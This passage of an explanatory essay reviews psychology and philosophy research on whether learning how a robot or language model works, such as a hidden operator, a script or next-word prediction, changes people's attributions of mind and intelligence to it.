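The shared effect can occur without a partner that has a mind. Stenzel and colleagues cite experiments in which a Japanese waving cat or a metronome produced it. They explain that a person with a single button has no particular reason to think of it as the left one. When something else produces movements or sounds on the right, the person starts to think of the button as being on the left, and the side on which the square appears starts to matter. The more similar the other thing's actions are to the person's own, the more the person needs to tell them apart by position.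 On this account, the description of Tombatossals may have changed how similar its button presses seemed to the person's own, without making anyone think it had a mind.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether belief matters. In *Neuroimaging of the joint Simon effect with believed biological and non-biological co-actors*, the joint Simon effect appeared whether participants thought their partner was a human or a computer, but not when they did the task alone. The paper also describes earlier studies in which believing that a human partner was in another room was enough to produce the effect, and others in which it was not. In one of the studies that found the effect, it disappeared when participants learned that their partner was a computer.

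### Whether ratings and reactions change together

In the experiment with Tombatossals, describing the robot as intelligent produced the shared effect, and Kory Westlund and colleagues report that it also led people to attribute more intentionality to the robot. *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues* describes a similar pattern. When people thought movements came from a human rather than a computer, they were more likely to call them smooth and pleasing to watch, and there was some evidence of more activity in brain areas involved in perceiving people and thinking about their minds.

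Ratings, behavior and brain activity don't always change together. The story about brain signals changed participants' ratings of intention without producing a shared effect, while the description in the scanner changed brain activity without reliably changing response times. In Chen and colleagues' study of language models, a video about word prediction made people respond more strongly to contradictory answers but barely changed their ratings of the models' minds.

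Even if two groups differ in both their ratings of a robot and their reactions to it, individuals who rate it higher may not react to it more strongly. In the 2013 paper, Stenzel and colleagues compared the shared effect with how close each person felt to Tombatossals. To show closeness, participants chose one of six pictures of two circles, ranging from completely separate to strongly overlapping. The correlation was slightly negative and not significant (r = −0.22). It was clearly negative among the 24 women (r = −0.55) but close to zero among the men. The researchers suggest that people may unconsciously integrate a robot into their sense of self but resist the idea when asked about it.

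A simpler explanation for the weak overall correlation is measurement noise. The shared effect averaged 5 milliseconds, and the reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds between people. Each person's score compares roughly 128 responses of one kind with 128 of another. If a person's response times vary by about 60 milliseconds between trials, which is typical of such tasks, chance alone would produce most of the variation between people. Such scores can show a difference between groups, but they are a poor guide to which individuals were more affected by the robot. Feeling close to a robot also isn't the same as thinking that it has intentions, so even a precise measurement might have found no correlation.

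## Why an explanation lowers attributions, or fails to

Adults rated a robot much lower on thinking after learning that it had a hidden operator, but watching R5's program run or learning how language models choose words barely changed people's ratings. A good theory has to explain both results. Psychology offers several candidate theories, which make different predictions about which kinds of information lower ratings and which ratings fall.

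### The need to predict

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three factors determine how much people anthropomorphise:

- **Elicited agent knowledge** is how easily ideas about humans come to mind and how well they seem to apply.
- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to understand and deal effectively with the things around us.
- **Sociality motivation** is the wish for company.

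In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley uses a car to illustrate effectance motivation. When the car starts, the driver has nothing to explain, but if it doesn't, "then you give it a mind". On this view, people treat something as having a mind when they can't predict it in any other way. Learning a machine's mechanism should therefore lower attributions if it gives people another way to predict what the machine will do.

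The main evidence for this idea comes from experiments that Waytz and colleagues published in 2010, which Waytz (2013) summarises in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*. In a survey, people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computers had minds. This could be because people who think of a computer as stubborn remember its failures better. But in three further studies, the researchers controlled whether a gadget or robot was predictable. In one, according to *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, participants read about gadgets that worked predictably or unpredictably. In all three studies, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable machines, which also produced more activity in brain areas associated with thinking about minds. *The Psychology of Free Will* (Nahmias, 2008) describes a result,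 discussed below, that limits this idea for human beings.

Another experiment varied people's motive to predict a robot's behaviour. All the participants watched videos of the robot, but only some received money for predicting what it would do, and those participants anthropomorphised it more. Waytz and colleagues also had people write about a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock that moved around and some animated shapes, describing two of the four in human terms and two objectively. People felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Waytz points out that this feeling may be an illusion, since nobody has shown that humanising a chess computer helps a player to beat it.

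These experiments changed how the machine behaved or how much people wanted to predict it, but none explained a mechanism. They therefore support the theory without showing that an explanation lowers attributions. Under the theory, an explanation should lower them only if it makes the machine more predictable. Learning ELIZA's rules does this, but learning that a language model predicts words does not, so the video that Chen and colleagues used should have changed attributions little, as it did.

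The theory fits the results for robots less well. The display for R5 greatly improved people's understanding, but their ratings of its intelligence stayed the same. Knowing about Robovie's operator didn't help anyone predict what the robot would say next, yet ratings of its thinking fell sharply.

An explanation may fail to lower perceived intelligence partly because having a mind and being intelligent are different things. A computer that keeps crashing may seem to have a mind of its own, but it doesn't seem competent or sensible, which is what the Godspeed questionnaire measures. So an explanation that makes a machine predictable could reduce the intentions people see in it while leaving its perceived intelligence unchanged or raising it.

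Waytz also cites an experiment by Barrett and Johnson that looks more like a reveal. People watched marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so more often. Waytz's explanation is that control made the movements predictable. But people who controlled the magnet also knew they were causing the movements, so they didn't need another cause. Giving people a timetable of the movements but no control would test whether predictability alone has this effect.

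Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, suggest that people may attribute less to robots as they meet them more often and understand their mechanisms better. This is a conjecture, and it combines exposure and understanding, which can have different effects, as Colombatto and Fleming's survey of ChatGPT users suggests.

### Rival causes

In causal discounting, learning of one cause makes people doubt another. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) introduces the idea with the example of someone who has a new sprinkler system, finds the lawn wet in the morning, and concludes that the sprinklers worked. The owner becomes less sure after reading in the newspaper that it rained overnight. The psychologist Harold Kelley gave an influential account of causal discounting in 1972. If each of several causes is enough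 to produce an effect, people who know that one was present no longer need the others to explain it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the sprinklers worked and a 25% chance that it rained, that neither affects the other, and that either always makes the lawn wet. The chance of a wet lawn is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%. Seeing the wet lawn should raise the owner's confidence that the sprinklers worked from 50% to 0.5 / 0.625, or 80%. Learning that it rained should lower it back to 50%, because the rain would have made the lawn wet whether or not the sprinklers worked.

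Khemlani and Oppenheimer call a return to the starting point "explaining away" and a fall below it "discounting", and they cite experiments that found each. A robot's good advice corresponds to the wet lawn. It raises people's estimate of how well the robot can think, and learning that an operator controls the robot should bring the estimate back to about where it was before the robot spoke. Checking this would require ratings from before the robot acts, after it acts and after people learn about the operator. Gary collected ratings only after the video, so the low ratings of the controlled robot could be either a return to the starting point or a fall below it.

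Learning that a robot has a human operator can reasonably lower people's view of its intelligence below where it started, if the two possible causes of its behavior are connected. Researchers often bring in an operator because a robot's own software isn't good enough, so the operator's presence is itself a reason to doubt the robot. Rain and a sprinkler, which can both explain wet grass, aren't connected in this way.

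Researchers disagree about how often people discount. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a 1998 review in which McClure found that people often discount too little or not at all. McClure also criticised experiments that put two causes at opposite ends of one scale, as Marchesi and colleagues' slider does. Many discounting effects disappeared when researchers avoided such scales. Gary's participants rated each candidate for credit separately, so their answers are better evidence of discounting.

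People discount one cause in light of another only if they see the two as rivals. Learning that the water came through a pipe gives the owner of the sprinklers no reason to doubt that they worked, because the pipe is part of how they work. Some people may see a program as a rival to thinking and say that a machine didn't think because it was following a program, while others may regard running the program as the way a machine thinks. Discounting should lower attributions only in the first group. This could explain why R5's display had so little effect on average, but nobody asked its viewers which view they held.

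### The same question about human decisions

The same problem arises for human beings, and an experiment suggests that people often treat thoughts and brain processes as competing explanations of a decision. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) asked students at Georgia State University to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. Each student read one of two descriptions of how Ertans make decisions. In one, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision. In both, these causes are themselves completely caused by earlier events.

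| Ertans' decisions come from | Ertans can act of their own free will | Ertans deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions and neurological processes | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The percentages leave out people who answered "I don't know", had taken a college philosophy course, or failed a check on whether they had understood the description. About a third of those who read about brain chemistry failed the check, and 75% of them said that Ertans could act freely. Including them raises the 18% to roughly 37%. The share for the psychological description stays near 70%, because people who failed that check answered much like those who passed. The gap then shrinks from 54 percentage points to a little over 30, which is still large.

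Many of those who failed the check wrote that Ertans are like us and that brain chemistry can't explain everything we do. They did not accept what the experimenter had told them, and neither did most of the Connect 4 players who heard QTrobot announce its operator. A smaller difference between the two descriptions is that the chemical one traces decisions back to genes and "physical environment", while the psychological one traces them back to genes and "upbringing", a word that brings other people to mind.

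Nahmias thinks people don't mind decisions having causes unless those causes seem to bypass a person's thoughts. Nahmias also reports earlier surveys about people whose behaviour was completely determined. In one scenario, a supercomputer predicts everything a person will do before the person is born. Across the scenarios, between two thirds and three quarters of participants still said that such people act of their own free will.

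These experiments measured judgments of free will and responsibility, not intelligence, so they don't show whether a description of the brain makes a person seem less clever. They do show that a mechanical description can lower attributions to beings who can plainly think, so such a drop isn't peculiar to machines. They also suggest that wording matters. The chemical description rules out any other cause, and the experimenter in the study by van Straten and colleagues similarly told children that a computer determined everything Nao did, whereas the video about next-word prediction included no such claim.

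### Credit that moves to a person

If the other possible cause of a robot's behavior is a person, people can credit that person instead of the robot. Among Gary's participants, the hidden experimenter gained about as much credit for ideas as the robot and its programmer lost.

This account predicts that revealing an operator will lower ratings more than explaining an algorithm, because no one is choosing the algorithm's actions as it runs. A script should fall in between, because its author deserves some credit but wasn't present when the machine acted. The evidence fits this order for operators and algorithms, but it comes from studies with different machines and questions. Nobody seems to have shown two groups the same video, telling one that a person was operating the machine and explaining an algorithm to the other.

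The account explains why people give the robot less credit better than it explains why they rate its abilities lower. A robot might give advice based on someone else's ideas even if it can have ideas of its own. But Gary asked what Robovie could do "in general", and those ratings fell too. Participants may have reasoned that they had seen no sign of the robot's own thinking, or they may have rated only what happened in the video.

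An experiment with the opposite result gives some support to the idea that people have the operator in mind. In Crowell's *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2019), 99 students heard either that a robot acted on its own or that a person in another room controlled it. They watched it chat with a student about its abilities and college football, then marked adjectives as true or false of the robot. Some saw a Nao and others a taller, less humanlike robot. The students attributed more humanlike social qualities, such as being friendly, polite and caring, to the remotely controlled robot (p = 0.02). The reported statistics imply a difference of about half a standard deviation.

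The researchers had expected the autonomous robot to seem more human, and they suggest that participants were describing the person behind the controlled one. This is plausible because "friendly" can describe a conversation or the operator, whereas Gary's questions were about Robovie's own capacities. But this was one of several measures, so the result could be due to chance. A better questionnaire would have separate questions about the robot and the operator.

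### Trouble with anything new

People may also lower their ratings because they work out what the machine can't do. A robot that plays back a script can give a perfect talk but fail to answer a simple question about it. Someone who learns of the script has good reason to expect that failure, even if they don't credit the script's author for the talk.

On this account, ratings should drop most on questions about new situations, and learning that a machine follows a script should lower them more than learning that it uses a flexible algorithm. Learning that a robot has an operator should lower ratings only if people conclude that the robot would be helpless without the operator. Explaining next-word prediction should have little effect, because most people have seen a chatbot answer questions that nobody could have prepared for.

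Children who saw Nao fail to cope with the answer "pizza" rated it much lower, but they had also heard that it couldn't think. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (Baker, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people discovered a robot's limits by working with it. In a simulated emergency with hazardous materials, participants and a robot moved among pretend victims. The robot couldn't perceive anything around it, so the participants had to report the victims' condition by radio. They rated the robot less trustworthy and less able to communicate than a comparison group rated a human partner. Participants who felt more conflicted about their answers also attributed less intention to computers. This fits the idea that visible limits lower attributions, although the participants learned nothing about the robot's program.

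Most experiments that reveal a machine's mechanism are poor measures of whether people expect it to handle new situations. People can call a machine "competent" or "intelligent" for what it just did without predicting how it will do next. The questionnaire in Baker and colleagues' second experiment includes "can solve new problems", "can navigate new spaces" and "learns from mistakes". If learning the mechanism lowers attributions by exposing the machine's inflexibility, these ratings should fall first. Nakajima asked how well robots would cope outside a laboratory, but the analysis did not separate captions about an operator from the others.

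### Giving the expected answer

If participants only want to please the experimenter, their ratings should move in the direction the experimenter seems to favour, change most on qualities the explanation mentions, and stay the same when the purpose of the experiment is hard to guess. The children's ratings of Nao and the effects of the companion video both fit the second prediction.

But this account doesn't explain why the video about next-word prediction changed ratings so little, since viewers could easily have guessed that it was meant to make language models seem less human. It also doesn't easily explain Crowell's result, which went against the researchers' prediction, unless participants misjudged what the researchers wanted. And hardly anyone could deliberately produce the differences of a few milliseconds found in the gaze experiments.

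Before the experiment, Crowell's participants filled in a questionnaire on social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The researchers used it to check whether the groups were comparable. The questionnaire can show whether a group has unusually many people with this tendency, but not whether participants have guessed the experiment's purpose. Asking them at the end what they thought the researchers expected would test that more directly.

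### Why people go on seeing a mind

People who accept an explanation may still have no reason to stop attributing a mind to the machine. For example, many of the children who met Tega saw no conflict between being made by a person and being able to think.

People may also respond to a machine before they reflect on how it works. According to Baker and colleagues, the three-factor theory assumes that people start by treating a machine as humanlike and correct themselves only if they have the knowledge and motivation to do so. Lonely people can have less motivation to make the correction because they want company. On this view, an explanation works only if people think of it while they are responding to the machine. A person could know how a chatbot works and deny on a questionnaire that it has feelings, yet still be polite to it.

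Daniel Levin, a Vanderbilt University psychologist who contributed to the paper, has found evidence for the reverse order. In one series of experiments, participants heard that a human, a computer or a robot had picked one of two objects on a table. The objects then swapped places, and participants predicted the next choice. Someone who thinks the robot wants a particular object should expect it to follow that object to its new place. Participants made very different predictions for humans and machines, and giving the robot a human shape didn't change this. They credited the robot with more of a goal only after closely watching it make a series of choices. In another study, people who answered quickly distinguished more sharply between humans and machines than people who took longer.

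If people start by assuming "it's only a machine", an explanation that confirms this won't lower their attributions. This would explain why telling people the mechanism sometimes had no effect, without supposing that they stubbornly anthropomorphize. Asking for ratings under time pressure could test whether people start from this assumption or first see a mind and then correct themselves. If they first see a mind, hurried participants should give higher ratings, and an explanation should affect them less. If they start by assuming it's only a machine, hurried ratings should be lower.

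Baker and colleagues investigated whether cognitive dissonance might make people reconsider. They define it as an awareness, often uncomfortable, of ideas that conflict with each other or with experience. To create it, they asked 122 online participants to write five to eight sentences on either why someone might believe in God or why someone might not. They expected writing about why someone might not believe to cause more conflict, because most Americans believe in God. All participants then watched a 34-second video in which a woman who can't find her keys turns round and sees a small robot holding them. Participants rated the robot on five items, including whether it has intentions and consciousness, and later answered six questions about how conflicted they had felt.

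People who reported more dissonance also saw more of a mind in the robot, with ratings 0.29 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of dissonance. But the essays hadn't produced the dissonance, which was almost equal in the two groups. The essays did affect the ratings directly, in an unexpected direction. People who had argued against belief rated the robot 2.18 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.72 for those who had argued for it.

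The second experiment, with 115 people, added essays on whether baseball is America's national sport and used 21 questions about the robot. It also measured dissonance at the start (for the previous days and weeks), after the essay and after the video. Dissonance about the essay and about the robot both predicted higher ratings of the robot, with coefficients of 0.24 and 0.22, while dissonance from before the experiment did not.

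The effect of the essays reversed, however.

| Subject of the essay | Argued for | Argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in God | 2.97 | 3.36 |
| Baseball as the national sport | 2.75 | 3.35 |

This time, people who argued against either idea rated the robot higher. Baker and colleagues traced the reversal to the new questions about specific skills, such as recognising objects and making plans. On the questions repeated from the first experiment, the difference was not significant. They suggest, very tentatively, that arguing against something may make people attribute fewer broad mental qualities but more specific skills.

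The link with dissonance appeared in both experiments, but it is only a correlation, because the essays never reliably changed how much dissonance people felt. The way people answer questionnaires could also produce it. In the first experiment, the average scores for dissonance and mind were both near the bottom of the scale, so a few careless people who ticked the middle of every scale would have scored above average on both. Nearly everyone described the video adequately, which suggests that few people did this. Some people may also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. The two dissonance questions on which agreement meant less dissonance had the weakest links with the robot ratings, as we would expect if this tendency played a part.

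An explanation that seems too simple for a machine's behaviour might leave some people more inclined to see a mind in the machine than before. The results from Baker and colleagues suggest this possibility, which the other accounts leave out. Learning how a machine works can create a conflict between what people have seen it do and what they now know about it. More conflict went with lower attributions in the emergency exercise, where the robot's limits were obvious, but with higher ones in the video, where they weren't. However, Baker and colleagues did not explain the robot to anyone, and they collected the data in 2016, long before most people had used a chatbot.

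### What each account predicts

The table sets out what should happen to ratings of the machine itself if each account were the whole explanation.

| Why ratings fall | Operator revealed | Script revealed | Algorithm shown running | Next-word prediction explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People no longer need the idea of a mind to predict the machine | Little change, since a person's choices are hard to predict | Large drop | Drop if people can now predict its actions | Little change |
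| A rival cause makes thinking by the machine unnecessary as an explanation | Large drop | Drop if people see the script as a rival to thinking | Drop if people see the algorithm as a rival to thinking | Drop if people see prediction as a rival to thinking |
| Credit moves to a person | Largest drop | Moderate drop, with credit for the author | Small drop, with credit for the programmer | Small drop, with credit for the developers |
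| People infer that the machine couldn't cope with anything new | Drop if the robot seems helpless alone | Largest drop | Depends on how flexible the algorithm looks | Little change |
| Participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants | Drop if the purpose is obvious | Drop if the purpose is obvious | Drop if the purpose is obvious | Drop if the purpose is obvious |

Gary's result for the operator fits both the idea that credit moves to a person and the idea that people infer the robot couldn't cope alone. To separate them, an experiment has to vary who controlled the robot independently of what the robot could do by itself. Everyone could watch the video of Robovie and the rock garden after reading one of four descriptions:

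- An operator controlled Robovie because its own software was switched off that day. The software can design many kinds of garden, even with unfamiliar materials.
- An operator controlled Robovie, which has no software for designing gardens.
- Robovie acted on its own. It had learned by trial and error to design many kinds of garden, even with unfamiliar materials.
- Robovie acted on its own. It had learned by trial and error to design this one garden, and any change would defeat it.

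Learning by trial and error matters because participants could credit a script's author instead of the robot. Participants would then rate how well Robovie can think and how intelligent it is. If ratings fall because participants credit a person instead of the robot, they should be low in both groups that read about an operator, even when the robot's software is excellent. If ratings fall because participants infer that the robot is inflexible, they should be low for the robot without software and for the robot that knows only one garden, whoever was in control. Both processes may be at work, and then the robot with an operator and no software should score lowest.

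With about 50 people reading each description, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations for either factor. Researchers would also need to ask participants whether they believed the description, since the story about switched-off software might sound like an excuse.

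## When a lower rating is a correction and when it is a mistake

A rating that falls after a reveal may become more or less accurate, whatever made it fall. A participant who lowers it only to please the experimenter may still end up right, while careful thought about the mechanism can lead to a wrong rating. To tell corrections from mistakes, we have to ask how a reveal should affect a reasonable person's judgement.

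### How a mechanism changes the evidence

Let C be a capacity, such as the ability to answer questions nobody prepared the machine for, and let B be behaviour that seems to show it, such as ten good answers. B is evidence for C if machines with the capacity are more likely to behave this way than machines without it. This can be written as P(B | C) > P(B | not C), where P(B | C) is the probability of B given C.

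Now suppose someone learns the mechanism, M. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(C | B, M) = P(C | M) × P(B | C, M) / P(B | M)

If M fully accounts for B, a machine that works this way is equally likely to produce B whether or not it has C. P(B | C, M) then equals P(B | M), the two cancel out, and

P(C | B, M) = P(C | M)

The behaviour no longer counts as evidence, so the correct rating depends entirely on how likely a machine with this mechanism is to have the capacity. That probability may be very low or close to one.

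Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 1,000 robots, 600 play recordings and 400 plan their answers. Each robot faces ten questions.

| | Robots | Can answer new questions | Answer all ten well | Answer all ten well and can answer new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play recordings | 600 | 30 (5%) | 120 | 6 (5% of 120) |
| Plan their answers | 400 | 360 (90%) | 280 | 270 (96% of 280) |
| All | 1,000 | 390 (39%) | 400 | 276 (69% of 400) |

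Someone who meets one of these robots without knowing its mechanism should start out 39% sure that it can answer new questions, and ten good answers should raise this to 69%. Learning the robot's true mechanism should then lower the figure to 5% if it plays recordings, or raise it to 96% if it plans its answers, even though either mechanism would explain the same ten answers.

Among the robots with recordings, 5% could cope with new questions, because they have good software that somebody switched off for the demonstration. One in five robots with recordings answers well whether or not it has this software, because success depends only on whether the questions match the recordings. The ten answers therefore don't change the observer's confidence that the robot could cope with new questions, which stays at 5%. "It plans its answers" explains the success less completely, since some robots plan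 badly. Good planners succeed three times in four and bad ones one time in four, so the answers still raise the observer's confidence from 90% to 96%.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine's mechanism can matter to whether it is intelligent, however good its behaviour is. He imagined a machine that converses perfectly for an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in that time and keep those in which the second person replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth.

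Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it in.

Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies only because there is a person at the other end. But the person on the radio hears the questions, while the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. A robot with a hidden operator differs from a scripted robot in the same way. Block also imagines a man called Jones who seems to be a genius because he plays chess against two grandmasters at once, but who is copying each grandmaster's moves and playing them against the other.

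Block's argument doesn't rule out intelligence in every machine, even though people program them all. He says that programmers who give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems haven't thought of its answers for it. The resulting intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however much the parents did to produce it.

Nobody could build the lookup machine. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but he thinks his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could last in the real world. Speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even if the machine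 stored one bit in every Planck volume (a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres) and filled all the space from which a signal could arrive before the test ended, it would run out of replies after about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than 6 seconds.

This helps to defend judging machines by their behaviour. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, holds that thinking, whatever it is, should have effects we can observe. Shieber's calculation suggests that a long conversation on any subject the judge chooses would be such an effect, because no machine could get through it by memory alone. But a four-minute video of a robot is a much weaker test, because the people who made the video chose the questions.

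McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the comparison with a toaster. If scientists one day write a program that models a human mind, other software could convert it into a table without anyone thinking up the replies. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives a small example of such a conversion. A program that multiplies numbers from 1 to 100 can calculate each product as needed, or look it up in a table of 10,000 products calculated in advance. McDermott argues that the table of replies would be an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

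If McDermott is right, learning that a machine looks up its replies isn't enough to rule out intelligence, because it also matters where the table came from. But the argument applies only to a complete table derived from a model of a mind, not to a robot that has a few dozen lines from a scriptwriter and no reply to an unexpected question.

### The AI effect

Block's example shows that some explanations should lower our opinion of a machine, but people may lower their opinion after any explanation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck complained in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine can solve a problem, people no longer regard solving it as a sign of intelligence, a tendency called the AI effect.

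People are partly right to rate a machine as less intelligent once they learn how it works. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Then programs that could do nothing else beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of moves. This was a good reason to stop treating chess skill as proof of general intelligence, but being able to explain how a program works doesn't by itself show that it lacks intelligence of any kind.

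Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, describes the same faulty inference about creativity. Most people think that creativity requires a special gift nobody can explain. They also think that anything a machine does can be explained, so they conclude that machines can't be creative. Minsky rejects the first step, because people may someday explain creativity even though they can't now. If explaining a system were enough to show that it wasn't intelligent, a complete explanation of a person's brain would show that the person had never been intelligent. Many of Nahmias's students made a similar inference when they denied free will to beings whose decisions came from brain chemistry.

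Minsky also discusses STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1965 to solve algebra problems stated in words. STUDENT guessed that "is" usually means "equals". It noticed that "Bill's father's uncle" resembles "Bill's father" without working out what the longer phrase means. Minsky suggests that meaning itself may consist of many connected tricks like these. People can recognise three things by counting them, by matching them with another set of three or by seeing a familiar shape, and if one method fails they switch to another. On this view, finding tricks inside a program doesn't prove that it understands nothing. Its understanding depends on how many tricks it has and how well they support one another, and STUDENT had only a couple of hundred.

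*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mechanical explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanical one is better. Most people accept that both neurons and hunger can explain why someone opened the fridge. Anyone who thinks a language model can't have beliefs because it only multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) therefore has to say why the same argument doesn't apply to neurons.

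### Operators, recordings and algorithms

When an operator supplies a robot's words, the words are evidence about the operator. Gary's participants who read that an experimenter was controlling Robovie were right to rate its thinking lower, because its good advice was no longer evidence that it was clever. The robot might still have had excellent software that nobody was using, but the operator's presence made this unlikely, so without other information it was reasonable to conclude that the robot lacked the ability.

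Ratings should fall only for what the operator controlled. This is largely what happened in Gary's third study, where participants gave Robovie less credit for ideas mainly when the experimenter supplied its speech.

A recording is even stronger evidence that the robot lacks the ability it seemed to have, because the robot would have said the same thing to anyone. It also gives people a reason to expect less from the next conversation, since a robot with an operator will probably answer sensibly but one playing a recording will do so only by luck.

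ELIZA responded to what people typed, but its rules leave little doubt that it didn't understand it. Weizenbaum predicted in 1966 that people would stop crediting ELIZA with understanding after reading its script. They are right to stop, because the rules copy a user's words without using their meaning. The rules are also easy to follow, but that is not a reason to lower the rating.

For other algorithms, whether a lower rating is correct depends on how the algorithm works and what people thought before. R5 responded to its surroundings without planning far ahead. Someone who thought it was mapping the room should lower their rating after learning this, while someone who thought it was driving around at random should raise theirs. The average could then stay the same even if everyone had corrected a mistake, so the flat averages in the R5 experiments don't show that the display taught people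 nothing about R5's intelligence.

### "It only predicts the next word"

This description explains very little of what a particular language model can do. It applies equally to the small models of the 2010s, which often lost track of the subject within a paragraph, and to models that settled open mathematical problems in 2026.

A model that solves an open problem can't be repeating a stored solution, because nobody has written one. A model that is good at mathematics is much more likely to solve the problem than one that isn't, even after we learn that both choose their words by probability. In symbols, P(B | C, M) is still much greater than P(B | not C, M). The mechanism doesn't fully account for the model's success, so that success is still evidence that the model is good at mathematics.

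A complete copy of the model's numbers would account for everything it writes. But nobody can tell from billions of numbers whether a model can do algebra, so people would still have to test it with problems.

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting the next word includes many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is logic. They also object that "it predicts the next word" fits any output after the fact but doesn't predict which tasks a model will manage, much as "matter in motion" fits everything a person does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that "it only crunches numbers" would be just as accurate. People prefer "it predicts words" because that describes what the training rewarded, and the paper argues that similar reasoning should lead them beyond word prediction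 too.

People who watched the video by Chen and colleagues and hardly changed their ratings of what language models know or remember therefore responded sensibly.

A better reason to lower a rating is that a model fails when someone changes the task slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Their example is an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, which suggests that they were repeating a familiar solution.

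But a single failure may have a narrow cause. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. People make comparable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. When a model makes this kind of mistake, people should lower their opinion of how carefully it reads familiar questions, but not necessarily of its ability to reason.

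### Intelligence, intention and consciousness

Learning a machine's mechanism can settle one question about it and leave others open. Block's lookup machine has no thoughts, yet its replies would be knowledgeable and sensible for the whole hour. Someone who accepts Block's argument could still rate the machine high for perceived intelligence on the Godspeed questionnaire. If ratings stay high after people learn the mechanism, they may be judging what the machine produces rather than whether it thinks.

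Whether a machine has intentions depends partly on how demanding a definition we use. Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be legitimate to attribute beliefs and desires in a modest sense, meaning internal states that represent something and guide behaviour in the right way. A recording of someone announcing a plan has no such states, but a program that chooses a chess move because it leads towards winning may have them. Explaining how the program plans could therefore support the claim that it wants to win. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looks for such states in research on the inner workings of language models and treats consciousness as a separate question. Learning in detail how a machine works could thus give people reason to see more agency in it.

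Consciousness is harder to judge from behaviour. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is sad. Language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could write this whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in this case the training is plausibly a rival to the mental explanation. People who took the chatbot's words as evidence that it was sad should therefore become less confident that it was.

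But this doesn't prove that the chatbot feels nothing. After discounting the sentence, we still need to estimate P(C | M), the probability that a system of this kind is conscious, and we can't do that from the mechanism without a theory of consciousness. For example, if feeling pain requires a body, a program without one can't feel pain, but cognitive scientists disagree about whether pain requires a body.

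Researchers could test whether learning how a robot works corrects people's judgement of its abilities. Participants would predict which of ten new questions the robot will answer correctly, learn how it works, and predict again. The robot would then try the questions. If the participants' second predictions were more accurate than those of a comparison group that learned nothing in between, the explanation corrected their judgement, whether it raised or lowered their ratings. Researchers can't test judgements of consciousness this way, because nobody has a correct answer to compare the ratings with.
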